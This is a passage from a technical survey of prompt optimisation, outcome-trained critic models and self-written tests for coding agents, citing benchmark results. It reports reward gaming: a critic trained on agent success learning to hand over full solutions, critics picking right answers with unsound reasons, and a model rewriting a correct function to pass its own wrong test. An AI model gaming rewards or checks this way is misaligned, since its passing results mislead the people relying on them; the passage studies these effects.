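$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k},$$

where n is the number of validation tasks, k is the number of prompts tested, and σ is how much the difference between two prompts' scores varies from task to task. When they ran GEPA on HotpotQA with DeepSeek V4 Flash, n was 100, k was 9 and σ was 0.181, which gives 3.8 points. The chosen prompt had gained only 1.3 points in validation, and on new questions it did slightly worse than the starting prompt. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, luck would explain about 3.4 points. GEPA gained 6.0 there, and the improvement carried over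 to new problems.

More attempts can make this worse. When Chen tripled the attempts on LiveBench-Math, the simpler method's validation score rose and its test score fell.

A model's judgement may sometimes be a useful check on the score. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent improving a prompt used what it had learned so far to choose one it had never validated. This prompt scored 52.0% on the 150 test examples, while the prompt with the best validation score got 49.3%, a difference of four answers.

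### Replications on newer models and smaller budgets

Giummarra and colleagues tested GEPA on two reasoning models. On 250 problems from MATH-500, it raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% with Qwen3.8-27B. DeepSeek's gain came mainly from giving complete answers in a form the scoring program could read, while Qwen's came from more correct answers. Neither model improved on HotpotQA, where a one-line prompt already worked about as well as GEPA's. In this version of the benchmark, the model received the relevant passages instead of having to search for them, so a better prompt had less room to help.

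*Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports no statistically significant gain in accuracy from structured prompt search on frontier reasoning models. It argues that a better prompt can fix problems with procedure or format but can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

GEPA also needs enough attempts to find a better prompt. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), it returned its starting prompt unchanged in 15 of 21 runs with 250 calls, and in 86% of 105 runs across several models. With 1,000 calls, it matched the score that the paper's own method reached with 250. Full validations are an obvious thing to cut. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) reduced them from 30 to 20 and spread the search more widely. At least one of its variants did better in seven of ten combinations of model and benchmark.

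### What can a text store that weights can't?

GEPA's advantage over reinforcement learning disappeared when the weights were trained for longer. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen et al., 2026), whose lead authors include GEPA's first author, trained Qwen3-8B on two tasks. In CodeIO, the model predicts the output of a Python function, and in HoVer-hard, it writes one follow-up search query for a HoVer claim. Training on CodeIO used about 280,000 attempts, nearly twelve times as many as GRPO had in the original comparison with GEPA.

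| Accuracy (%) | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.8 | 2.6 |
| GEPA prompt, weights unchanged | 30.2 | 10.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.4 | 19.7 |
| GEPA prompt first, then reinforcement learning | 41.5 | 19.3 |
| Prompt and weights updated in turn | 43.7 | 22.9 |

Starting weight training with GEPA's prompt made no lasting difference, probably because the model eventually learned what the prompt contained. Alternating between weight updates and prompt revision gave the best results. After every six weight updates, GEPA revised a set of up to eight prompts, and the model's attempts at each problem were divided among them.

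Alternating between GEPA and reinforcement learning also helps when the model almost never succeeds. On a puzzle about finding a path through a network, reinforcement learning alone made almost no progress for 250 updates. With GEPA added, the reward began to rise after about 50 updates, because the written feedback showed where each path went wrong. The improved prompts then produced a few successes that reinforcement learning could use to update the weights.

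The prompts that Tiwari and colleagues print are mostly lists of past mistakes to avoid. The CodeIO prompt includes instructions to keep full precision in every calculation and never make up a number. Such rules can stop a model from guessing, but the ability to do long calculations has to come from the weights. In mathematics, almost all the improvement came from updating the weights, which raised accuracy from 20.0% to 47.2%. But the model in that test was poor at following instructions, so it may have made little use of its prompts.

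A text can store facts if the feedback supplies them, as the manuals did for the AMD chip. A text written for one model can also work for another. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 mini. But a model has to read its prompt every time, and a long list of lessons can fit the training tasks too closely. On PUPA, Chen's 270-token prompt scored 4 points higher than GEPA's, which had 1,180 tokens and included exceptions drawn from particular training cases.

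Developers can replace a prompt without affecting what the model knows, whereas further training can damage old abilities or make later learning harder. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, and it then learned almost nothing from further training on HoVer-hard. A model that had learned mathematics through changes to both its prompt and its weights learned HoVer-hard about as well as one with no earlier training. But a model trained this way may depend on its prompt. On CodeIO, the jointly trained model scored 43.1% with its prompt and 25.1% without it.

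## Can success and failure teach a model to give better advice?

In GEPA and Feedback Descent, a score determines which edits to keep, but the model that writes the critiques isn't trained on the result. A success bit can train that model too. If an agent reads some advice and then succeeds, training makes similar advice more likely, so nobody has to write an example of a good critique. Outcomes can also train models that predict the chance of success and agents that write tests.

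### How Caddie scores a piece of advice

*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caddie, a version of this method. Caddie starts with two copies of the small model Qwen3-4B, one as the agent and one as the critic, and trains only the critic.

The agent begins a task, and the program stops it at a random step among the first ten. The critic reads everything so far and writes 16 critiques, each with an analysis and advice. The program makes 16 copies of the situation, adds a different critique to each, and lets the agent finish. A critique gets a reward of 1 if the agent then succeeds and 0 if it fails. The program uses these rewards to update the critic with a method similar to GRPO.

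Suppose the program stops the mug agent at desk 1, just after it has picked up the mug. The advice "use the lamp beside you" should lead to success nearly every time, and "search the other desks" much less often. All 16 continuations start from the same situation, so any consistent difference comes from the advice. Zhang recommended this replay test for actions, and Caddie applies it to advice.

A single continuation is a noisy test of a critique. If the agent succeeds a quarter of the time regardless of the critique, about four of 16 useless critiques will earn a reward. These chance rewards average out over many groups, and Polezhaev and colleagues got similar final results with five continuations per critique. As with GRPO, a group with identical rewards provides no training signal, so the program discards it.

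Caddie needs a verifier only during training. Afterwards, the agent calls the critic like any other tool, up to three times per task, and neither model receives an oracle signal of whether the work is correct. The objection that Reflexion relies on such a signal therefore doesn't apply to Caddie.

Researchers had trained critics on outcomes before Caddie. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a critic for code that first learns to imitate critiques based on test results, then is rewarded when the revised program passes the tests. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used no imitation stage and rewarded a small advisor only for the results of the model it advised.

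In one test, GPT-4o mini wrote reviews for five users, each with an undisclosed preferred reading level. The reward was 1 if a judge model found the level right and 0 otherwise. After training, 99.6% of the reviews matched the user's preference. The advisor had learned the preferences from binary rewards, without either model having them at the start, although there were only five to learn.

### How much the training added

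Polezhaev and colleagues tested Caddie on ALFWorld and on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require two to four linked facts. On MuSiQue, the agent searched either 20 supplied passages or Wikipedia.

| Success rate of Qwen3-4B (%) | MuSiQue, supplied passages | MuSiQue, Wikipedia | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 21.6 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B as critic | 23.3 | 16.1 | 20.2 |
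| Kimi K3 as critic, prompted only | 29.1 | 19.2 | 30.2 |
| Caddie | 46.9 | 21.1 | 49.7 |

The untrained critic is the fairest baseline because it started from the same weights and the agent could call it just as often. Training improved on this baseline by about 24 points with supplied passages and 29 on ALFWorld, where the critic was trained on only three of the six types of chore. With Wikipedia, training added 5 points, and Caddie's lead over Kimi K3, a larger model, could be due to chance.

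Training the agent directly worked slightly better than giving it a critic, raising its score with supplied passages from 21.6% to 49.7%. Asawa and colleagues also found that direct training worked better on translation. A trained critic is therefore most useful when developers can't change the agent's weights, as with a commercial model they can only prompt.

The gains from training the agent and training its critic can also add up. Polezhaev and colleagues trained the agent until it stopped improving, froze it, and trained a new critic to advise it. The agent's success rate rose from 49.7% to 63.6%. The critic trained with the original agent raised the improved agent's success rate to only 51.7%, which suggests that much of what a critic learns is specific to its agent's weaknesses. With Wikipedia, however, the old critic did about as well as the new one, which had trained only on supplied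 passages.

### When advice makes an agent worse

Polezhaev and colleagues also gave the critics to three larger agents. The table shows results on MuSiQue with supplied passages.

| Agent's success rate (%) | No critic | Untrained Qwen3-4B | Kimi K3 | Caddie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4 | 34.8 | 36.0 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 55.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6 | 34.4 | 30.2 | 51.0 |

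Kimi K3's score fell by more than 8 points when it took advice from another copy of itself. This fits the earlier finding that models often make their own work worse when they review it without being told whether it succeeded. The untrained 4-billion-parameter critic also lowered Qwen3-4B's score on ALFWorld, from 23.8% to 20.2%. But each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so that drop could be chance.

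Advice from an untrained model can make an agent perform worse. On 25 tax-return problems, an untrained advisor cut GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%. After Asawa and colleagues trained the advisor, accuracy rose to 76.8%. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Steer, Don't Solve* that advice from an untrained Qwen3-4B lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 20.4% to 16.8%. Advice from the same untrained model raised five other agents' scores by 0.2 to 8.2 points, so whether it helps or harms depends on which agent receives it.

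Polezhaev and colleagues give an example of harmful advice. An agent asked for the exact title of a research paper had already found it, but the untrained critic told it to check a co-author's university. The agent spent its remaining steps on this and never gave a valid answer. The Caddie critic instead told it to submit the title. In another case, the untrained critic recommended a refund to a card that the customer hadn't used for the order.

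A critic can lower an agent's success rate even when it wasn't trained on outcomes. Agent-RRM, which learned from a teacher model's critiques and scores, lowered Qwen3.8-27B's success on airline customer service from 74.4% to 49.4%. It was designed to review finished attempts, so it may not be suited to giving advice mid-task.

Even with a Caddie critic, results can depend on when the advice arrives. When the program gave one critique at a fixed step, Qwen3-4B succeeded on 17.8% of MuSiQue questions with advice at step 3 and 30.9% with advice at step 4. Letting the agent decide when to ask removes the need to choose a step, but some fixed steps worked better than the agent's own timing.

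### How far does good advice transfer?

Caddie's critic trained only with Qwen3-4B, but it raised the three larger agents' scores by 9 to 13 points when they were given passages. When they used Wikipedia instead, Kimi K3 gained 6 points and the other two gained less than one point each.

Polezhaev and colleagues then tested the MuSiQue critics on web research and on customer service for a shop and an airline. The critic trained on Wikipedia raised the average score in all six combinations of agent and task, by 1 to 8 points. The critic trained on supplied passages raised it in five, but lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score on web research from 48.8% to 44.5%. These test sets are small. The airline set has only 20 tasks, and Qwen3.8-27B's gain there with the Wikipedia critic was six more successes in 160 attempts.

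Asawa and colleagues trained a tax advisor with GPT-4.1 mini, and it raised the score of the much stronger GPT-5.2 from 67.2% to 85.6%. Their translation advisor added nearly 13 points to GPT-4o mini's score but less than 2 to that of GPT-5, which already did almost as well as a human expert.

None of these gains shows that written advice is better than a scalar score. A model that predicts the chance of success can choose among several attempts, and Polezhaev and colleagues say a fair comparison of the two would need matched procedures and computing budgets. They did not run one, and they do not claim that text is superior.

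### When the critic supplies the answer

Caddie's reward doesn't distinguish between advising the agent and doing its work. Suppose general advice on a maths problem leads to success 70% of the time, while a complete, correct solution, which the agent copies, leads to success every time. The complete solution earns more reward, so training favours it. Polezhaev and colleagues saw this happen in maths, where the critic increasingly wrote out solutions after a few hundred updates. A critic that does this can help only with problems it can solve itself, and it may learn nothing that carries over to other tasks. Asawa and colleagues found no significant gain when a 7-billion-parameter advisor helped GPT-4o mini with MATH-500 problems.

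Polezhaev and colleagues therefore recommend Caddie for tasks in which the agent still has to gather information. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In the search for a paper title, the trained critic's advice included the exact title to submit, even though it was instructed not to complete the task. The advice was still useful because the agent had the evidence and only needed to act on it.

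Gandhi and colleagues call the equivalent in programming "backseat driving". With Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic, Qwen3-32B solved 40.6% of SWE-bench Verified when the critic could suggest code and 26.8% when it could give only high-level advice. A check of 50 tasks suggests that copying explains much of the difference. The agent copied more than 30% of its final change from the critic in 23 tasks when the critic could suggest code, and in one task when the advice was high-level.

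Small critics learned to imitate Claude's high-level advice, then to prefer the critiques that a judge model rated best. This training did not use task outcomes. The best critic raised six agents' scores by 5.6 to 16.0 points. Part of the largest gain probably came from getting the agent, GLM-4.7-Flash, to submit a solution at all. It did so in 36% of tasks on its own and 83% with the critic, whose set-up included reminders to submit before the step limit.

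### Right verdicts from unsound critiques

Rewarding a critic only for the final result can also leave it bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained critics to help a model revise its answers to school maths problems. A critic rewarded for every correct revised answer became too cautious and left many errors in place. Changing the reward to 1 for fixing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for preserving a right one made the critic too aggressive, which put more right answers at risk. The paper's remedy first rewards the critic for judging the original answer correctly, then adds a reward for correct revisions while keeping the reward for judgement.

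A model can also choose the better response but write an unsound critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that compare two responses, write a critique and name the better one. Developers usually train them on whether they choose correctly. In one example, a model compares two explanations of the French Revolution, calls both factually correct and prefers the first for its structure. The first is better, but the human critic's reason was that the second contains historical errors.

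When there are only two options, a guess is often right. Suppose a model finds the real flaw in 40% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It will choose correctly 70% of the time, and 43% of its correct choices will be guesses. Wang and colleagues found that the critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 44% of those by a 7-billion-parameter model. The same mismatch was very rare in maths, where it is hard to reach a correct answer by bad reasoning. The 26% and 44% figures may be somewhat high, because the study counted a critique as flawed if it didn't match a human's, and a sound critique can make a different point.

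Their remedy adds a bonus to the reward for a correct choice when the critique makes the same main points as a human's. A second model learns to predict the bonus for examples without a human critique. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy on seven test sets from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, but its individual scores average 63.4%.) The critiques also became more useful. When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised programs using only the critiques, 87.2% were correct, compared with 82.3% for critiques from a model trained on choices alone.

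Caddie's critic can't earn its reward just by picking one of two options, because the agent still has to complete the task. But the agent can succeed even when the critic's diagnosis is wrong, and Polezhaev and colleagues scored whether the agent succeeded, not whether the critic's analysis was sound.

### Training the agent on successful corrections

A success bit can also select which corrections an agent learns from. In Re-ReST, Dou and colleagues have a second model read each failed attempt and the environment's feedback, then write a corrected version. The agent trains on the corrections that succeed, along with its own successes, and needs no critic afterwards.

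Corrections help most when the agent rarely succeeds. On ALFWorld, Llama-2-7B solved 8.9% of tasks before training and 37.3% after training on its own successes, which covered only 11% of the training tasks. Corrections raised the coverage to 48%, and the trained agent then solved 51.4%. On HotpotQA, where a larger Llama model already solved more of the training questions, corrections raised its final score only from 27.6% to 29.6%.

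Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, apply the idea to tools that fail. They built 557 simulated environments and added errors such as time-outs, modelled on errors from real tools. Nine models attempted the tasks, and an analyser compared successes with failures to write rules for recovering. The program then returned the learner, Qwen3-8B, to the point just before an attempt first went wrong and showed it a relevant rule. It kept the continuation only if the verifier passed it, and removed the rule from the training example so that the learner had to absorb the rule into its weights. A final stage combined reinforcement learning with token-level credit from a copy of the model that could see the rules, much as SDPO uses feedback.

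Agent-Reflex averaged 58.6% on five tests of tool use, compared with 40.2% for the original model and 44.7% for the same model with Reflexion. Agent-Reflex builds its environments with Agent-World's method, and Agent-World reached 53.6%, so much of the gain may come from practice in varied environments. On one test with faulty tools and confusing users, removing the examples of recovery from the model's own mistakes lowered the score from 45.9% to 41.3%, which is more direct evidence that learning to recover helped. Unlike Re-ReST, the method relied partly on stronger models, because its rules also drew on attempts by models with up to 284 billion parameters.

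## Can an agent rely on tests it wrote itself?

Code seems well suited to learning from success or failure when tests are available, because tests take little compute to run and a failed test also shows what went wrong. Benchmarks come with tests that determine success, although the agent can't see them. In real use, a developer who asks for a new feature usually has no test for it yet, so the agent has to write its own tests to get a success signal.

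An agent can invent test inputs fairly easily, but to write the expected output, it must know what a correct program would return. If it has misread the request, it may write a wrong program and a test that the program passes (a false pass). If it gets the expected output wrong, a correct program fails the test (a false fail).

### Reflexion's mixed results in programming

In the programming version of Reflexion, GPT-4 writes tests from the problem description. The software discards any that aren't valid code and keeps up to six of the rest. GPT-4 then writes the program and runs it on these tests. If the program fails, GPT-4 writes a reflection and revises the program. Shinn and colleagues tested this in 2023 on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems, and on 40 hard problems from the LeetCode website. The last two columns compare the results of the agent's own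 tests with those of the official tests.

| | GPT-4 alone (%) | Reflexion (%) | Passed own tests but wrong (% of passes) | Failed own tests but right (% of fails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 | 1.4 | 40 |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0 | 68.0 | 13 | 37 |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 | 16.3 | 59 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 | 16 | 51 |
| LeetCode Hard, Python | 7.5 | 15.0 | – | – |

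Shinn and colleagues attribute the difference between the two Python results to false passes, which were rare on HumanEval and common on MBPP. In their loop, a false pass is worse than a false fail because the agent stops and submits the wrong program. After a false fail, the agent gets another turn and may notice that the test is wrong and leave the program alone.

False passes can explain why Reflexion gained little on MBPP in Python, but not why it did worse than GPT-4 alone. When a wrong program passes, the agent stops and submits it, which scores no worse than submitting it without testing. MBPP in Rust had about the same rate of false passes, yet Reflexion gained 4.5 points there. Unless the drop in Python was chance, the agent must have broken some correct programs. This could happen after a false fail, if the agent changes a correct program to satisfy a wrong test and submits the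 new version because it passes. On MBPP in Python, 59% of the programs that failed the agent's tests were correct, the highest share in the table.

An experiment on the 50 Rust problems removed one part of the method at a time. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With reflections but no tests, it solved 52%, because it had no tests to show when a program was already right and kept making harmful edits. With tests but no reflections, it solved 60%. The tests and the compiler caught errors, but the revisions didn't fix them. With both, it solved 68%. These scores are only four problems apart, so the experiment is weak evidence that debugging without reflection doesn't work on hard tasks.

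Reflexion did not help a weaker model, StarChat-beta, which averaged 26% on HumanEval over eight runs both with and without it. Shinn and colleagues also list programs that are hard to test with fixed inputs and outputs, such as those that produce random results, call outside services, vary their output with the hardware, or do several things at once.

### Debugging against faulty tests

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* that Reflexion checked programs against the hidden tests before repairing them. If so, part of its gain came from the results of those tests, although Shinn and colleagues describe a loop that relies on the agent's own tests.

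To measure what a model can do without that help, they had four models write a program and ten tests for each problem, then revise the program up to twice. In one condition, the model was told only that its program had failed. In another, it also saw the failed test's input, the expected output and the actual output. The table shows results on a version of HumanEval with 80 times as many official tests as the original.

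| Problems solved (%) | First program | Official tests, with details | Own tests, verdict only | Own tests, with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 86.6 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 69.5 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 79.3 | 75.6 |

Every model improved with official tests and got worse with tests it wrote itself. On this benchmark, all four models did better with details from the official tests than with the verdict alone. With the models' own tests, adding details made the results even worse. A wrong expected output gives the model a specific wrong target, while a model told only "failed" can still reread the problem and conclude that its program was correct.

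In one example, GPT-4o wrote a correct function, but its own test expected 1 when the right answer was 4. After seeing the test fail, GPT-4o rewrote the function to match the test.

On HumanEval, 85% to 90% of the self-written tests had the right expected output, but only 45% to 59% of the ten-test suites contained no mistake, and one mistake is enough to fail a correct program. When GPT-4o wrote 20 tests per problem instead of ten, the share of fully correct suites fell from 59% to 48%, and its results after revision also fell slightly.

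The damage also depends on how often the first program is right. GPT-4o solved 92% of the original HumanEval problems on the first try, and about 41% of the test suites it wrote contained an error. If those errors were spread evenly across problems, and the suites caught every wrong program, more than 80% of the programs that failed their tests would be correct. With the same suites and a first-try success rate of 46%, the share would be about a quarter.

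This helps explain why GPT-4o gained from its own tests on LiveCodeBench, where it started at 46%. Learning only whether its code passed those tests raised its score to 49.1%. The other three models gained nothing overall, mostly because they broke correct solutions to easy problems.

Chen, Tao and colleagues also tried withholding each test's verdict and expected output. The model saw only the test's input and the values of the program's variables as it ran, and had to judge whether those values made sense. After two revisions, all four models scored 0.5 to 1.6 points higher on LiveCodeBench than with their first programs. Running the code can therefore help a little even when the model's expected outputs are unreliable.

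### When the program and the test share a mistake

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) applies an older engineering term, common-mode failure, to code and tests that come from the same misreading. The code passes the tests because they contain the same mistake.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much seeing the code contributes to this. They collected wrong programs from five models and, for each task, kept the one that failed the fewest official tests. The same model then wrote tests, either from the task description alone or in the conversation that contained the wrong program. A test counted as detecting the fault if the wrong program failed it and a correct program passed it.

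Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the code. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its tests afterwards did not close the gap, and neither did writing more tests. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to check its tests, it produced nearly twice as many as it did from the description alone, but they detected fewer faults.

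The difference seems to come from the expected outputs. Tests written from the description often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than the other tests did, but they were better at flagging it as wrong. *Coding Triangle* (2025) is consistent with this. When a model wrote only the test inputs and a correct solution supplied the outputs, the model's programs passed up to 5% more often than on the official tests. When the model also wrote the outputs, its programs passed up to 40% more often.

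Writing the tests first is thus an easy improvement, but tests written this way still missed three-quarters of the faults in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment. The researchers deliberately chose faults that were hard to detect, and the five models were mostly small, so a stronger model would probably do better on ordinary bugs. Starting a fresh conversation also doesn't help if the model would misread the description the same way again.

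The problem persists in real software repositories. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) examined code changes, called patches, that had passed model-written tests. Among first patches, 50 of 229 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o failed the withheld evaluation. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined the first self-test passed in each of 893 runs by Qwen3.6-27B. Even when the agent had run the file or module where the hidden tests belong, 28% of the patches were wrong.

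Stopping at such a false pass may do less harm than it seems, because most agents that stop there would have failed anyway. In runs with mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent program, 25% to 34% of those that passed a self-test did so with a wrong patch, but only 2% to 6% later reached a correct one.

### Do agents need to write tests at all?

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied six models on SWE-bench Verified, where the agent could decide whether to test. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the 500 tasks and wrote a new test file for 2.4% of them. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% and wrote one for 83.6%. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote one for 97.6%.

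The models differ in ability, so this comparison can't show what testing contributes. Chen, Peng and colleagues therefore reran four of them with changed instructions, telling two to write new tests and the other two not to.

| | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Change in text read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, told to write tests | 359 | 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, told to write tests | 371 | 366 | −4% |
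| Kimi K2 Thinking, told not to | 317 | 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, told not to | 300 | 291 | −33% |

None of the changes in tasks solved is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved the same number of tasks in total, though it newly solved 27 and no longer solved another 27, which gives an idea of how much results vary between runs. But the experiment is too small to show that tests are useless. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2. The experiment also let all the agents run the repository's existing tests or try out code without saving it to a test file.

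The contents of the test files may partly explain why the effect was small. The five models that often wrote tests used more commands that print a value than commands that check one. On tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about four print commands for every check. These agents used their tests largely to see what the code did. Printed values don't give a pass-or-fail result, so the agent still has to decide whether they are right.

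### What one reliable bit from outside adds

Newer agents still have this problem. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, series of 20 requests in real Python projects. Each request built on the agent's earlier work, and hidden tests recorded failures without reporting them to the agent. On average, the agents completed about 95% of requests one at a time, but only 51% of the series ended with all tests passing.

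Even if earlier mistakes had no effect on later requests, an agent with a 95% success rate per request would complete only 36% of 20-request series without an error, so the low total is not surprising. Giving agents the same request on different code provides better evidence that unnoticed mistakes do damage. Agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when the code contained an earlier unnoticed mistake than when they started from the developers' own version. Agents' earlier work that had passed the hidden tests was almost as good a starting point as the developers' code.

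The agents usually submitted work once their own tests passed, but passing these tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. Asking another model to check didn't solve the problem either. Cuadron and Gupta had each model review 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong, and the models' verdicts were right 53% of the time. Some accepted nearly everything, while others rejected about half of the correct code.

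A single bit from the hidden tests helped much more. After each failed request, the agent learned that verification had failed and got one chance to repair its work. The share of completed series rose from 51% to 59%. Restarting the agent without the message did not help, so the gain came from the bit, not the extra turn. But the repairs sometimes broke features that had worked, and the share of series in which this happened rose by 3 to 9 points.

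More detailed feedback would have helped further. With GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming the failed tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. Repeating the bare message for up to eight rounds left more than 40% of the mistakes uncorrected.

Wrongly rejecting correct work also did less harm than in the 2025 study. When Cuadron and Gupta randomly rejected correct work by GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, the work still passed after about 98% of the resulting repair rounds. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the completion rate by at most 2 percentage points. However, the agents were told only that their work had failed, so they had no wrong expected output to imitate.

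### ExecCritic: one agent tests and another repairs

Most developers have no hidden tests to generate this message, so a second agent would have to provide it. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) introduced such a system for repairing software.

An agent's tests can share the mistake in its code. Suppose a bug appears only when a function receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this case may change the function, test it on a non-empty list and conclude that the bug is gone. Writing more tests may not help, because the agent still overlooks empty lists.

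ExecCritic divides the work as follows:

1. A test agent reads the bug report and the faulty code, but not the proposed repair. It writes a test for one behaviour.
2. A control program runs the test on the faulty code. The test must fail there, since otherwise it hasn't captured the bug. The agent has up to five tries.
3. A repair agent separately writes a patch.
4. The control program runs the test on the patch. If the patch fails, the repair agent sees the output, but not the test's code, and may revise the patch up to five times. It can't change the test.
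5. If the patch passes, the control program submits it. The repair agent can also submit a failing patch if it believes the test is wrong.

If step 2 produces no usable test, the system submits the first patch. In one real case, a function in the web framework Django had to reject any argument of the wrong type. The first patch skipped the check when the argument was an empty list. The test caught this, and a one-line change fixed it.

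A failed test's output can also show the repair agent where to look. In the documentation tool Sphinx, a bug split the type "dict(str, str)" at its comma. The repair agent first edited an unrelated part of the program. After the failed test printed the garbled text, the agent found the code that had produced it.

### Bad tests made the repair agent worse

A test that fails on the faulty code may still require the wrong behaviour. Tao and colleagues therefore counted a test as valid only if it also passed on the developers' repair. They used this check only to evaluate the tests, not to select them for the repair agent. Both agents were versions of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified.

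| Source of the test | Valid tests (%) | Tasks solved, original repair agent (%) | Tasks solved, trained repair agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, first patch submitted | – | 61.2 | 68.3 |
| Original Qwen | 22.2 | 57.3 | 64.6 |
| Trained Qwen | 62.2 | 64.1 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8 | 65.3 | 73.5 |
| Official tests (oracle signal) | – | 69.4 | 77.6 |

With the original repair agent, tests from its own model cut the success rate from 61.2% to 57.3%, while tests from GPT-5.6 raised it to 65.3%. The original Qwen's tests did harm even though it wrote them without seeing the patch, so separating the test writer from the repair agent was not enough. Whether feedback helped depended on the quality of the test. Tao and colleagues didn't run a version in which the repair agent wrote the fixed test itself, so the results don't show how much the separation contributed.

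Imperfect tests can still be useful. More than a third of the trained Qwen's tests were invalid, yet they raised the success rate of both repair agents. One reason may be that a repair agent can ignore a test it considers wrong.

### Training the two agents

The test agent first learned from 5,000 recorded examples by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which raised its share of valid tests from 22.2% to 39.6%. Doubling the number of examples added nothing. Tao and colleagues then used GRPO, with a reward based on whether the test was valid and how well it separated right patches from wrong ones. For the second part, they ran each test on up to eight patches whose official verdicts they knew, and calculated

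$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{right patches that pass}}{\text{all right patches}} + \frac{\text{wrong patches that fail}}{\text{all wrong patches}}\right).$$

A valid test received a reward of 1 if its balanced accuracy was perfect, 0.5 if it was at least 0.8 and 0.2 otherwise, while an invalid test received 0. For example, a valid test that passed three of four correct patches and failed all four wrong ones would have a balanced accuracy of 0.875 and receive 0.5. This GRPO stage raised the share of valid tests to 62.2%. When GRPO started from the original model instead, the reward stayed low, probably because most groups of attempts contained only failures.

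The repair agent trained with one official test per task as its feedback. Its reward was 1.5 for a correct first patch, 1 for a correct patch after revision, and at most 0.2 for a patch that failed the full official tests. The higher reward for a correct first patch discouraged the agent from submitting careless work and relying on the test to find the errors. Without this higher reward, first patches were right 66.4% of the time instead of 68.3%, and the final success rate was 71.4% instead of 72.6%.

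Together, the trained agents solved 72.6% of tasks, 11.4 points more than the original repair agent solved without tests. Better first patches accounted for 7.1 points of this gain, and testing and revision for the other 4.3. A repair agent that had ordinary training and never practised revising from test feedback reached 70.3% with the same tests.

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison behind the 11.4-point gain didn't use equal computing. The full system also spends computing on writing the test and revising the patch, and they don't report what fresh attempts would have achieved with the same amount. Neither agent needed official tests in the final evaluation, but both had learned from official verdicts in training.

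The test agent's skill also varied by programming language. After training only on Python, it wrote valid tests for 66.7% of Rust tasks and 58.3% of C++ tasks, but for 26.1% of C tasks and 2.4% of Java tasks.

### Why one good test may not be enough

A stronger model can benefit from its own tests without extra training. When GPT-5.6 wrote both the code and the tests on SWE-bench Verified, its success rate rose from 81.5% to 85.7%. Official tests raised it to 89.7%, about twice the gain.

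On the harder SWE-bench Pro, however, GPT-5.6's own tests raised its success rate only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while official tests raised it to 73.4%. The model could use good feedback on these tasks, but its own tests rarely provided it.

Tao and colleagues suggest that the tests covered too little. The median task in SWE-bench Verified has one official test that the repair must turn from fail to pass, and the average is 3. In SWE-bench Pro, the median is 3 and the average is 14. ExecCritic writes a test for one behaviour and submits the patch as soon as that test passes. On a task with several requirements, a patch can therefore pass a valid test and still miss the requirements that the test doesn't cover. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so this explanation is unproven.

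## Is debugging a failed program better than starting again?

When a program fails correct tests, the model can either debug it or discard it and write a new one. (Tests the agent wrote itself are often incorrect.) Human programmers usually debug, but every repair uses computing that could have gone into a new program.

### Counting the cost of a repair

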